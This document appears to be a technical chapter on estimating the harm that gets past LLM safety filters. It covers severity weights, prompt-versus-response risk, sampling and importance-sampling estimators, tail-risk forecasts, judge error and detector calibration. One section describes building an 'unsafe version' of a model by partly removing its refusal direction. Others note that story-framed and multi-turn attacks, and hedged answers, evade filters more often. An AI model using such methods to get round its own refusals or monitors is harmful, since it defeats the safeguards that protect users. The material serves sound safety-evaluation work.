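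Motive also matters, because many people who ask for help with a threatening message may never send it, while a well-funded group may accept a high cost to carry out an attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) considers other factors, including how far an attack can scale, whether the damage is reversible and how likely defenders are to notice. Easy requests are common, but their frequency is not evidence that people carry them out, and the prompt distribution already accounts for it.

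The finding about refusals relies less on these assumptions because it depends only on the order of the costs. However, easier requests might just be milder ones within the same severity level. The pattern also may not hold for every model. In a smaller Llama model, Chen and colleagues found that an internal refusal signal was strongest at cost 5, second strongest at cost 1, and weakest at costs 2 and 3.

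Other researchers combine severity and likelihood in one label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes an OpenAI training method, rates a response as "high" if its worst-case severity is high or if moderate harm is very likely. This is convenient for grading, but readers can't tell from the label which condition was met, and multiplying it by a likelihood would count likelihood twice.

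### Weights based on the prompt

A prompt and the response to it can differ in severity, so the severity weight should not rest on the prompt alone, even though a prompt is easier to rate than every answer a model might give. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to highly severe. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and annotators labelled the prompts and responses independently.

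Severity fell from prompt to response in 763 pairs (61%), stayed the same in 447 (36%) and rose in 40 (3%). Of the 447 unchanged pairs, 364 were safe prompts with safe answers, and only 83 were harmful prompts with equally severe answers.

| Severity | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low or above | 854 | 141 |
| Medium or above | 618 | 46 |
| High | 344 | 7 |

Prompts outnumber responses at every severity level, so prompt-based weights would overstate the unfiltered harm in this sample by a factor of between 6 and 49, depending on the numbers assigned to the levels. The error would also be larger for some filters than for others. A filter that mostly blocks requests the model would have refused anyway, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, would get credit for preventing severe harms that would not have happened.

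Prompt-based weights can also miss harm. In this sample, 32 of the 141 harmful responses (23%) followed safe prompts, so someone who reviewed only the 854 responses to harmful prompts would miss them and find only the other 109. However, 29 of the 32 were of low severity and none was of high severity. If low, medium and high severity had weights of 1, 10 and 100, the missed responses would account for only 5% of the harm. So although the prompt is a poor measure of severity in this sample, it is a fairly good guide to where the worst responses will appear.

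Hu and colleagues caution that their prompts do not represent real traffic, and the four categories leave out weapons and hacking. The gap between prompt and response also depends on the model. *HarmProfile*, which collects more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, reports that harmfulness increases with a model's capability. Weights based on one model's answers may therefore be too low for its successor.

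### The same answer for different users

Even the prompt and response together may not determine the severity. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The language model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile.

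Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate o3's ratings against a large set of human ones, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The scale is ordinal, so we can't tell from a two-point drop how many times worse the advice is.

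A filter that reads only the text can't tell vulnerable users from others, so a prompt's severity weight should be the average harm across the people who send it. Suppose advice to fast for three days does no harm to 95% of those who ask for it and 20 units of harm to the other 5%. The weight is then 1, whereas a judge who imagined a typical user would set it at 0. The average should cover the people who ask rather than the general population, since people with eating disorders may ask about fasting more often than others do. If the service also adjusts its filter to the user's age, it needs a separate weight for each age group.

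A judge who reads only the conversation may underestimate the harm to vulnerable people, even when users describe their circumstances in the prompt. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts users said they would be most likely to disclose or those professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without a user profile.

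### What the user could already do

One prompt that Hu and colleagues publish describes the thumbscrew as an early modern instrument of torture. The model's answer explains how the device crushed fingers, and annotators rated the answer medium severity for violence. A reader could find the same explanation in a history book, so the answer probably didn't make anyone more dangerous.

Srivastava's incremental loss corrects for this by subtracting a counterfactual baseline, the harm that would have happened anyway. In the previous section's lock example, working instructions had a severity of 10. If users who were refused would turn to an online video instead, and 80% of the harm would still happen, the response adds only 2 units of harm. This correction can change which filter looks best, because some kinds of harm depend on the model much more than others.

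Scoring rubrics approximate the baseline in different ways. *CourtGuard* (2026), a filter framework, gives a medium threat score to partial methods that reduce the effort needed by 30–60% and a low score to widely available principles. However, the harm added depends on more than the effort saved, because halving the effort changes a lot if the user would otherwise have given up but little if they would have persisted anyway.

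*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores responses on four components worth up to 25 points each. One component is how far the content goes beyond public sources. If the points are simply added, complete and practical instructions copied from a library book could score 75 out of 100, even though they might add almost no harm.

The result also depends on what the baseline includes. Suppose two companies offer chatbots that give the same dangerous answer, which is available nowhere else. If each company counts the other's chatbot as part of the baseline, both can claim to add no harm, although the answer would be unavailable if both blocked it. A baseline of books and websites would avoid this problem, but it would overstate how much harm one company can prevent by acting alone. Srivastava requires an assessment to state its baseline, which at least lets readers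 see which one the developer chose.

### Testing the weights

Even a careful developer will be unsure how many minor harms are as bad as one extreme harm. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with different weights. For filters A and B, with the other severities unchanged, the daily totals are:

| Severity of an extreme harm | Harm with A | Harm with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 | 491 |
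| 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,100 | 590 |

If w is the severity of an extreme harm, filter A leaves 100 + 0.004w units of expected harm and filter B leaves 490 + 0.0001w. The totals are equal when w is 100,000, so the developer only needs to know whether w is above or below that value. If the plausible range for w lies entirely on one side, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

The other weights need the same check. If an extreme harm still counts as 100,000 but a serious harm counts as 10 instead of 20, A leaves 475 units and B leaves 405, so halving a weight that looked uncontroversial breaks the tie in B's favour.

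If the uncertainty is handled by averaging over the possible weights, the answer depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a developer thinks an extreme harm is equally likely to be as bad as 10,000 or 1,000,000 minor ones. With a minor harm as the unit, the average total is 2,120 for A and 540.5 for B, so B looks better. With an extreme harm as the unit, the average is about 0.009 for A and 0.025 for B, so A looks better, even though the developer's beliefs are the same. The break-even ratio of 100,000 minor harms to one extreme harm doesn't change with the unit, so it is more useful to publish alongside the score.

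## Estimating the score from sampled prompts and responses

The formula for expected residual risk adds up every possible prompt and response, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a working service. A developer has to estimate it from a sample. With a random sample of n exchanges from the service's own traffic, the estimate is a plain average:

estimate of R = (1/n) × sum over the n exchanges of s(x, y) × a(x, y)

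The estimate leaves out D(x) and P(y | x) because common prompts and likely responses already appear more often in the sample. The n exchanges must include those the filter blocked, even though they add nothing to the sum.

### Real traffic and benchmark sets

A random sample of traffic has the right mix of prompts but contains very little harm. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a judge who reads 1,000 exchanges will find about one harmful response, and probably none that the filter missed. Benchmark sets contain plenty of harmful requests, but Chen and colleagues found that the proportions are wrong, with too many requests that are hard to carry out.

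Reweighting can make a benchmark resemble traffic. Each text of a given kind gets a weight equal to that kind's share of traffic divided by its share of the benchmark. The shares in the next table are invented, but the miss rates are those Kramár and colleagues measured for one Gemini probe.

| Kind of attack | Miss rate | Share of benchmark | Share of attacks in traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
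| Short prompt | 8.58% | 33.3% | 90% | 2.70 |
| Several turns | 26.25% | 33.3% | 8% | 0.24 |
| Rewritten as a story | 42.46% | 33.3% | 2% | 0.06 |

The benchmark's raw average miss rate is 25.8%. After reweighting, it is 10.7%, so a developer who used the raw figure would overstate the miss rate by a factor of more than two.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few texts now count for most of the result. One measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use to monitor content sampling at Pinterest:

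effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If the benchmark has 100 texts of each kind, its effective sample size after reweighting is about 122, although it contains 300 texts.

The method also assumes that attacks of a given kind are as hard to catch in the benchmark as in real traffic. It can't account for kinds of attack missing from the benchmark, because there are no examples to reweight. A developer still needs some real traffic to find out which kinds of attack occur and how often.

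### How social platforms measure what gets through

Social media companies have a similar problem, and they publish estimates of the harmful content that remains after enforcement. Meta's measure, prevalence, is the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated total number of views. Reviewers label a sample of views, and for some types of violation Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Meta publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare to estimate precisely.

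The latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), show two notable changes within six months:

| Content | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

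Meta attributes the rise in violent content to world events. Prevalence, like expected residual risk, rises with the amount of harmful material that arrives. The company reports mistaken removals separately, as enforcement precision, which averaged about 91% on Facebook.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, has reviewers check the videos, and estimates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16–0.18%, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021) reported that this figure was for the last quarter of 2020.

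The rate depends on the rules as well as the videos. It rose slightly when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Counts of removals are more recent but don't measure the rate. Raj (2026) reports in *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* that YouTube removed 11.15 million videos between April and June 2026. That number could grow because YouTube caught more violations or because people uploaded more videos.

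These rates resemble expected residual risk, but they divide by the views that happened, so they estimate P(harmful given passed), and they count every violating view equally. Chatbots are also harder to sample than social platforms. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's response, so each label covers far fewer views than a label on a popular post. Almost everything a chatbot writes is also part of a private conversation, and Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram from its measurement.

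### Sampling suspicious responses more often

Pinterest uses its safety models to decide which content to label. In the configuration that Dobi and colleagues describe, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the sample. The risk score affects which items the judge sees but not the verdict. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, which cancels the oversampling.

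A chatbot developer could do the same with responses that pass the filter. Suppose that out of 1,000,000 delivered responses, 10,000 have detector scores just below the threshold and the other 990,000 have much lower scores. A judge reads 1,000 from each group and finds 50 harmful responses in the first group and 2 in the second. Each harmful response found counts as 10 in the first group and 990 in the second, so the estimate is 500 + 1,980 = 2,480 harmful responses, or about 0.25%. Without reweighting, the estimate would be 52 out of 2,000, or 2.6%.

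Four fifths of that estimate depends on two responses. The total would be 1,490 if the judge had found one harmful response in the low-scoring group instead of two, and 3,470 if it had found three. Sampling by detector score works best when the detector gives harmful responses high scores. A filter's worst misses are the harmful responses that its detector scores very low, and the method draws these least often. Choosing the sample with a different detector from the one in the filter would reduce this problem.

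In a simulation with rare violations and a noisy risk score, Dobi and colleagues got narrower confidence intervals from this method than from sampling by views alone. They also report that at Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. User reports would probably be an even worse guide to prevalence for a chatbot, because a user who asked for dangerous instructions and received them has no reason to report it.

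### How often one prompt leads to a harmful answer

A sample of traffic contains only one response to most prompts. A model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply, so one response gives little information about the response distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testers can miss this way by sending 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models, without jailbreaks.

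They generated one answer to each request by greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. Then they generated 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary randomness. A small judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
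|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B depended on the number of answers sampled per request. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen in small samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers per request.

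The last column counts a request in full whether 1 or 9,000 of its 10,000 answers are harmful, so it doesn't estimate average harm. If each of the requests behind Llama's 74.0% had produced exactly one harmful answer, only 0.0074% of all Llama's answers would have been harmful. The column matters most to an attacker who can keep asking. Calculating expected residual risk requires the harm probability of each prompt, which is the share of the model's answers to it that are harmful.

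### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Estimating a harm probability of one in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the difference. If U(y | x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives answer y, and h(x, y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is:

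estimated harm probability = (1/k) × sum over the k answers of h(x, y) × P(y | x) / U(y | x)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, the unsafe version does so with probability 0.2, and the ratio P/U is the same for every harmful answer, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. With 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

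To build the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model generates text makes it more likely to comply.

Removing too much of it makes the unsafe version write answers that the original model would almost never give. The ratios then become very uneven, and a few answers dominate the estimate. To keep the versions close, Angell and colleagues can either blend the two models' probabilities at each step or let the unsafe version write only the opening and the original model write the rest. They choose the settings on 10% of the requests by searching for the combination closest to an ideal sampler, which would draw only harmful answers, in proportion to how often the original model gives them.

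Across the benchmarks, the estimates matched those from brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts when tested on harmless but leading questions.

The evidence is strongest for harm probabilities that brute force can also measure. The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. Even at a harm probability of 0.1%, that many samples would yield only about ten harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², a rate at which brute force would need about 200 billion answers to expect one harmful one. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company can use it on its own model but an outside evaluator often cannot.

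### Forecasting risk on prompts nobody has tested

An accurate harm probability for one prompt may differ greatly from the probability for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the model's refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. If the other 24 rewordings had harm probabilities near zero, the average over all 25 would be about 0.8%, but a benchmark with only the original wording would give about one in a million.

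The researchers then used the harm probabilities of tested prompts to predict the worst one among n new prompts. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most t, then:

P(at least one of n new prompts exceeds t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new prompts include at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the risk in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, though, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, while real users will ask about things that no benchmark contains.

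The formula is unreliable when t is higher than any harm probability in the test set, because F(t) is then estimated as 1 and the predicted risk is zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, addresses this by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution and extending it beyond the data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had already applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

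One forecasting method fits a power law to the ten highest harm probabilities in a test set. Under this law, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest harm probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a harm probability of 10⁻⁴. The magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, for the most dangerous in 100,000.

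Rare prompts like these can dominate the average as well as the worst case. Each prompt adds its frequency times its harm probability to the average, so the one-in-100,000 prompt adds about 17 times as much as the one-in-100 prompt. In such a case, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts would usually miss most of the risk.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on four Claude models, with prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

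The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast could be badly misleading.

Most of these tests also measured harm by the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas, because that is quick to compute. Importance sampling could instead estimate the real harm probability. The forecasts would still assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

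### Adding the filter to the estimate

Both studies estimate what a model produces before any filter acts. To estimate expected residual risk, the importance-sampling formula needs a severity weight and a chance of passing in place of h:

estimated harm for prompt x = (1/k) × sum over the k answers of s(x, y) × a(x, y) × P(y | x) / U(y | x)

Averaging these estimates over prompts sampled from traffic gives an estimate of R. The change can make the estimate much less reliable, even though it looks small. In this invented example, all harmful answers have a severity of 1, and the filter blocks blunt ones but lets hedged, indirect ones through.

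| Harmful answer | Probability, original model | Probability, unsafe version | P/U | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.00009 | 0.199 | 0.00045 | Blocks |
| Hedged | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Passes |

With 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, the standard error is about 11% of the true value without the filter and about 100% with it. The unsafe version often produces harm, but mostly of a kind the filter catches, so a sample contains only one hedged answer on average. About 37% of samples contain none, giving a residual risk estimate of zero.

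In this example, the absolute error hardly changes while the risk falls to a tenth. A filter can also increase the absolute error. With a perfect sampler for the unfiltered model, every sampled answer would contribute the same amount, so the estimate would have no sampling error. If a filter then blocked half of those answers, the blocked ones would contribute nothing, and the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

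One remedy is to choose the unsafe version with the filter in place, so that it tends to produce answers that are both harmful and likely to pass. Angell and colleagues' selection procedure would allow this if the developer replaced h with s × a. Running the filter before the judge also saves effort, since blocked answers contribute zero regardless of the judge's verdict. If the filter is a probe, it must read the original model's activations as that model processes the finished answer, because the researchers have altered the unsafe version's activations.

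### How many responses a judge must read

The miss rate may be above zero even when a test finds no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses among 3,000 independently sampled harmful responses is (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 0.1%, so the test supports an upper limit of about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not a tighter one. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit as 3/n when there are no misses in n trials. By this rule, about 7,500 randomly sampled views with no violations would support an upper limit of 0.04%, the figure Meta gives as an example for terrorist propaganda.

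Finding 3,000 harmful responses is the slowest part, because at a base rate of 0.1% a judge would have to label about 3 million randomly sampled responses. Dobi and colleagues report that their system labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers. At those rates, a model judge would need about three days and the human reviewers about 300.

Directly estimating the share of responses that are both harmful and delivered would take just as many labels as estimating the miss rate. With a base rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of at most 0.1%, that share is at most one in a million. A judge who labelled 3 million random responses and found no delivered harm would reach the same limit, because 3 divided by 3 million is one in a million.

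When violations do turn up, precision becomes the main cost. For a rare violation with prevalence θ, the number of random labels needed for a 95% interval of θ ± d is approximately:

n = 1.96² × θ / d²

Taken at face value, Meta's range of 0.07–0.08% for nudity on Facebook has a midpoint of θ = 0.075% and a half-width of d = 0.005%. An estimate that precise would take about 1.15 million random views, and halving the width of the interval would quadruple that number. Sampling more heavily where violations are likely can reduce the number of views needed.

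A developer can avoid most of this work by having testers write 3,000 harmful prompts and counting how many the filter misses. The resulting upper limit on the miss rate applies to the testers' prompts, and multiplying it by the base rate of harmful requests in traffic assumes that ordinary users' harmful requests are as easy to catch. A developer can also estimate misses from the detector's own probabilities, but the estimate is only as good as the calibration of those probabilities.

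Severity makes the problem harder, because the rarest harms may have the largest weights. In the earlier example of filters A and B, one extreme harm occurred per 100 million responses before filtering, so a sample of 3 million would have a 97% chance of containing none. The estimate for filter A would usually be near 100 units per million responses, when the true value is 500. The rule of three doesn't help, since it is based on the number of misses and not their size. Statistical guarantees for weighted harm need a limit on how large a single loss can be.

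### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these calculations treat the judge's verdict as the truth. When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose 100 responses in a million are harmful, and the judge recognizes 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
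| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's count is almost eleven times too high, and 92% of its flags are false. Missed harms affect the count much less here, since a judge that recognized every harmful response would still flag about 1,100. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their model judge mainly to avoid false flags, while requiring it to recognize a minimum share of violations.

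The standard repair is the Rogan–Gladen correction. If r is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here the flagged share is 0.109%, so the corrected share is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.01%, which matches the true share. But the result depends on knowing f very precisely. If the developer thought f was 0.09%, the corrected share would be about 0.021%, twice the true share. If the developer thought f was 0.11%, the corrected share would be slightly negative.

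Estimating f to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 false flags, which requires about 384,000 responses known to be harmless. The correction moves much of the labelling work from the traffic sample to the test of the judge. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally publish the uncorrected figure, but apply the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, f is more than nine tenths of the measured prevalence.

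Checking only the flagged responses often takes less work. A person who reads the 1,090 flagged responses can remove most of the false flags without reading the other 998,910, but will miss the ten harmful responses that the judge cleared. Several judges can also vote. Meta may have two people review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. If three judges each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless responses independently, a majority would wrongly flag only about three per million. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because everyone finds the same borderline cases difficult. Expert reviewers at Pinterest typically find that the model judge's false flags are borderline content.

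Changing the judge can change measured harm even when actual harm stays the same. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to new reviewer training and procedures. Meta also announced there that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. It attributes the later fall in nudity on Facebook to better enforcement, but some of the fall could come from the new measurement method.

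Judge error also affects the results for repeated answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 even if the model never complied. The actual error rate was probably lower, because only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged answer. If all those flags were false and the errors were spread evenly over the requests, the judge would wrongly flag about two answers in 100,000. At that rate, false flags alone would make about 18% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B appear to produce a harmful answer, far below the 74.0% reported. This comparison assumes the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes are a possible source of error.

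Importance sampling can magnify the effect of a false flag. In the earlier example, a harmful answer from the unsafe version had a ratio of 0.0005, but a refusal would have a ratio of 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25, because the original model refuses more often. One wrongly flagged refusal among 1,000 answers would add 0.00125 to the estimate, when the true value is 0.0001. A person should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest ratios first.

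The judge's errors may also be correlated with the filter's, because a model judge that resembles the detector may miss the same disguised answers. Suppose 100 harmful responses pass the filter, and the judge recognizes 90% of harmful responses in general but only 50% of these. It would find 50, and correcting with r = 0.9 would raise the estimate only to about 56. Dobi and colleagues guard against a similar problem by measuring the judge's error rates on content drawn the same way as the main sample. For a safety filter, that means having people check the judge on responses the filter let through.

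## What calibrated detection probabilities contribute

A judge can read only a sample of a service's responses, but the detector in the filter scores every one. If its scores are calibrated, a developer can use them to choose a threshold and to estimate how many harmful responses pass. Both calculations depend most on the very low scores that nearly all responses receive, and the usual measures of calibration are insensitive to errors in that range.

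### How researchers measure calibration

A detector is calibrated if this holds for every score p:

P(harmful | score = p) = p

The most common measure of departures from this rule is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the texts into bins by score and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over the bins of (share of all texts in the bin) × |share of the bin that is harmful − average score in the bin|

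Suppose 90% of the texts have scores averaging 0.02, and 5% of these texts are harmful. The other 10% have scores averaging 0.9, and 80% of them are harmful. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

Papers on guard models often bin texts by confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own verdict, rather than by score. Liu and colleagues compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. A text with a score of 0.0001 and a text with a score of 0.9999 both have a confidence of 0.9999, so this method puts misses and false alarms in the same bin.

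The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome y, which is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum over the n texts of (p − y)²

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the detector separates harmful texts from harmless ones. If 1% of responses are harmful, a detector that gives every response a score of 0.01 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but is useless as a filter. Its Brier score is 0.0099, compared with 0 for a perfect detector. The difference is small because when harm is rare, any detector that gives everything a low score will have a low Brier score.

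### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a response has a probability p of being harmful, a miss costs s and a false alarm costs c. Passing the response has an expected loss of p × s, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. Blocking is better when p × s is larger than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as:

p > c / (c + s)

With c = 1 and s = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A response with a 10% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 2 units if it passes and 0.9 units if the filter blocks it, so the filter should block it even though it is probably harmless. The common default threshold of 0.5 minimizes expected loss only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

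| Severity of a miss, with c = 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% |

One threshold is not enough for a detector that covers several kinds of harm. If the detector gives a separate probability for each kind, the filter should multiply each probability by the severity of that harm, add the results, and block when the total exceeds c times the probability that the response is harmless. For example, a response might have a 3% chance of being a minor insult (severity 1) and a 0.01% chance of being an extreme harm (severity 100,000). The expected loss from passing it is 0.03 + 10 = 10.03, nearly all from the less likely harm. If the detector reported only a 3.01% chance of "harm", the filter could not calculate this loss, which is the reason to block.

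The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If responses with a score of 0.03 are actually harmful 10% of the time, the 4.8% threshold lets them pass at an average loss of 2 units, more than twice the loss from blocking them. The last row of the table is also hard to use in practice. At a true rate of 0.001%, a judge would have to read 100,000 responses to expect to find one that is harmful, so almost nobody could check whether a score of 0.001% is accurate.

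Some guard models don't produce usable scores between the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text, one that returns only a label and one that writes out its reasoning first. In the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores are zero or one, so moving the threshold from 50% to 4.8% would change almost nothing. When limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

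### Counting misses without labels

Calibrated scores also give an estimate of the filter's errors without any labels:

expected misses = sum of p over the responses that pass

expected false alarms = sum of (1 − p) over the responses that the filter blocks

The table of 10,000 responses in the first section had ten misses among 9,712 delivered responses. Suppose 9,512 of these had a score of 0.0005 and the other 200 had a score of 0.026. The expected number of misses would be 4.8 + 5.2, or about 10, which matches the table. If the 288 blocked responses had an average score of 0.3125, the expected number of false alarms would be 288 × 0.6875 = 198, which also matches.

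To estimate expected residual risk, a developer can multiply each calibrated probability of harm, p, by the average severity of harmful responses of that kind, add the results, and divide by the number of all responses. The developer could compute this estimate every day and see within hours if it rose. Estimating the risk from a random sample of traffic can instead take millions of labels.

The estimate works because the filter's decision depends only on the score. If the scores are calibrated, the texts that pass are harmful as often as their scores imply. This no longer holds if a second filter blocks some of those texts. A text that passes both filters is less likely to be harmful than the first detector's score implies, so adding up that detector's scores would overstate the number of misses. A developer with two filters needs a probability based on both scores.

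Rounding can also make the sum wrong. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which tests a model that turns police crash reports into probabilities, describes a "resolution floor" for models whose scores take only certain values. If δ is the smallest score above zero, w₀ is the share of texts with a score of exactly zero, and the scores are calibrated, then:

base rate = average score ≥ δ × (1 − w₀)

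Suppose a guard reports the probability of harm in whole percentages, and 0.1% of responses are harmful. If the guard is calibrated, at least 90% of the responses must score zero, and none of those can be harmful. If only half score zero, the average score is at least 0.5%, five times the base rate, however well the guard ranks the responses.

### Errors that hardly change the ECE

Suppose a filter passes 990,000 of a service's million responses and gives each a 0.0001 probability of being harmful, but the actual rate among them is 0.0003. The scores imply 99 missed harmful responses, while the actual number is 297. This threefold underestimate adds only about 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, to the expected calibration error (ECE).

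The ECE measures the gap between 0.0001 and 0.0003 by subtraction, but the ratio matters when counting misses. A detector that gave 0.5002 instead of 0.5 would have the same gap, yet its count would be almost exactly right. The Brier score is even less sensitive because it squares the gap. Among these 990,000 responses, the Brier score is only 0.013% higher than it would be if the detector gave the correct score.

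Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is more sensitive to the error. It is −log(p) for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, averaged over all texts. In this example, the threefold error in the score raises log loss by only about 5%, which a developer comparing detectors on a benchmark could easily attribute to chance.

The scores can be checked directly by labeling a sample of the responses that pass. Among 50,000 responses scored at 0.0001, a judge should find about 5 harmful ones if the score is right and about 15 if the true rate is 0.0003. The judge would also have to wrongly flag far fewer than one in 10,000 harmless responses. Estimating misses from the scores therefore requires no labels day to day, but confirming that the scores are right takes tens of thousands of labels, both at the start and whenever the traffic or the model changes.

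### What the Brier score averages over

The Brier score can be interpreted directly as an expected loss, though not necessarily that of any particular service. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, consider a developer who learns the costs only when the detector goes into use and then sets the threshold to match them. They prove that if all cost proportions are equally likely, the developer's expected loss equals the Brier score.

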